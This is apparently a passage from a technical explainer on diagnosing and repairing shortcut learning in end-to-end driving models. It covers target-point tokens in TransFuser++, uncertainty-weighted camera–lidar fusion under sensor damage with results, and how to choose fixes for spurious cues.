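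Attention pooling didn't eliminate the shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues found that TransFuser++ still steered aggressively towards a target point in the next lane, regardless of the traffic there. They traced this partly to a small network after the attention layers, which adjusted the path using the target point. They removed that network and supplied the target point as a token alongside the scene, so that the model could weigh the two together. The driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 34.1 to 40.7. Adding the previous and following target points raised it to 42.1, a gain within the variation between runs.

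There was a price. The car left its route more often, because it no longer snapped back to the target points after a mistake.

### Weighting sensors by their condition

Attention can also go to the wrong place because a sensor is degraded. If mud covers part of the camera lens, a network that combines camera and lidar data has no direct measure of which image regions are still reliable. Tao, Jin and colleagues inferred this weakness from the design of existing models and then confirmed it by simulating faults in CARLA (*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, 2026).

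Their method trains one network per sensor to estimate the uncertainty V in each part of its input. The training images contain simulated faults, such as mud, glare and missing laser returns, and a mask M records the damage at each position from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The target for the damaged image is

log V_target = log V_clean + αM

With α = 3, complete damage should multiply the uncertainty by e³, or about 20. The model then multiplies the features at each position by

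weight = trust × exp(−ηV)

where η is a learned positive number and the trust value divides the weight between the two sensors. If η is 0.5, a clean position with V = 1 keeps 61% of its strength before the trust value applies, while a muddy one with V = 12 keeps about 0.2%. The trust value depends on the more reliable parts of each sensor's input, so one patch of mud doesn't make the model distrust the whole camera. It never falls below 0.15.

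| Damaged sensor | TransFuser driving score | Score with reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

These are closed-loop results on the original Longest6 routes. Tao and colleagues didn't compare their method with others designed for damaged sensors, and their main comparison includes no drives with both sensors intact, so any loss of performance in normal conditions is unknown. The uncertainty estimate barely responded to shifted colours, and it could no longer identify usable regions when a sensor failed completely.

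A map of these weights shows which parts of the input the model scores as reliable. A clear view of empty sky can get a high weight, so the map isn't a guide to what matters for driving.

### Matching the repair to the fault

If a model ignores something it needs, the developer should first check that the sensors can detect it. TransFuser++ fails to give way to emergency vehicles approaching from behind because it has no rear camera and lidar alone can't distinguish an ambulance from an ordinary van, so more training data wouldn't help. If the object is visible, the model needs examples in which nothing else predicts the right action. For PlanT 2.0, these would include construction signs without cones. For perception networks, HUDD can select images that resemble known failures. Checking the class weights in the training loss takes less work than either approach.

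The choice of fix for a spurious cue depends on where the cue is and whether the developer can identify it. Dropout suits speed or steering angle, because each has its own input. If the cue is a visible object that the developer can name, a more direct fix is to add recordings in which the object appears but the expert doesn't take the usual action. OREO is an option when nobody knows what the cue is. In a simulator, the mask search by de Haan and colleagues can identify inputs to exclude, but it requires trial drives. Removing a cue may also lead the model to use a substitute, as when PlanT 2.0 used the speed limit in place of its own speed.

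If the model attends to the right object but uses it wrongly, hiding that object during training is unlikely to help. The developer can check whether the network's internal features contain the correct information. TransFuser's features did, which suggested a problem in the pooling step. If the design preserves the information, the training recordings may lack contrasting cases, such as construction sites that block the car's lane and others that don't. Before retraining a model like Alpamayo, the developer can use guidance during sampling to test whether it can already produce a safe plan.

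After the repair, the developer should repeat the test that exposed the fault. Cheng and colleagues changed the steering angle again and found that the planner with dropout was less sensitive to it. A higher driving score alone wouldn't have shown this, because a model can improve in other situations and still use the same shortcut.
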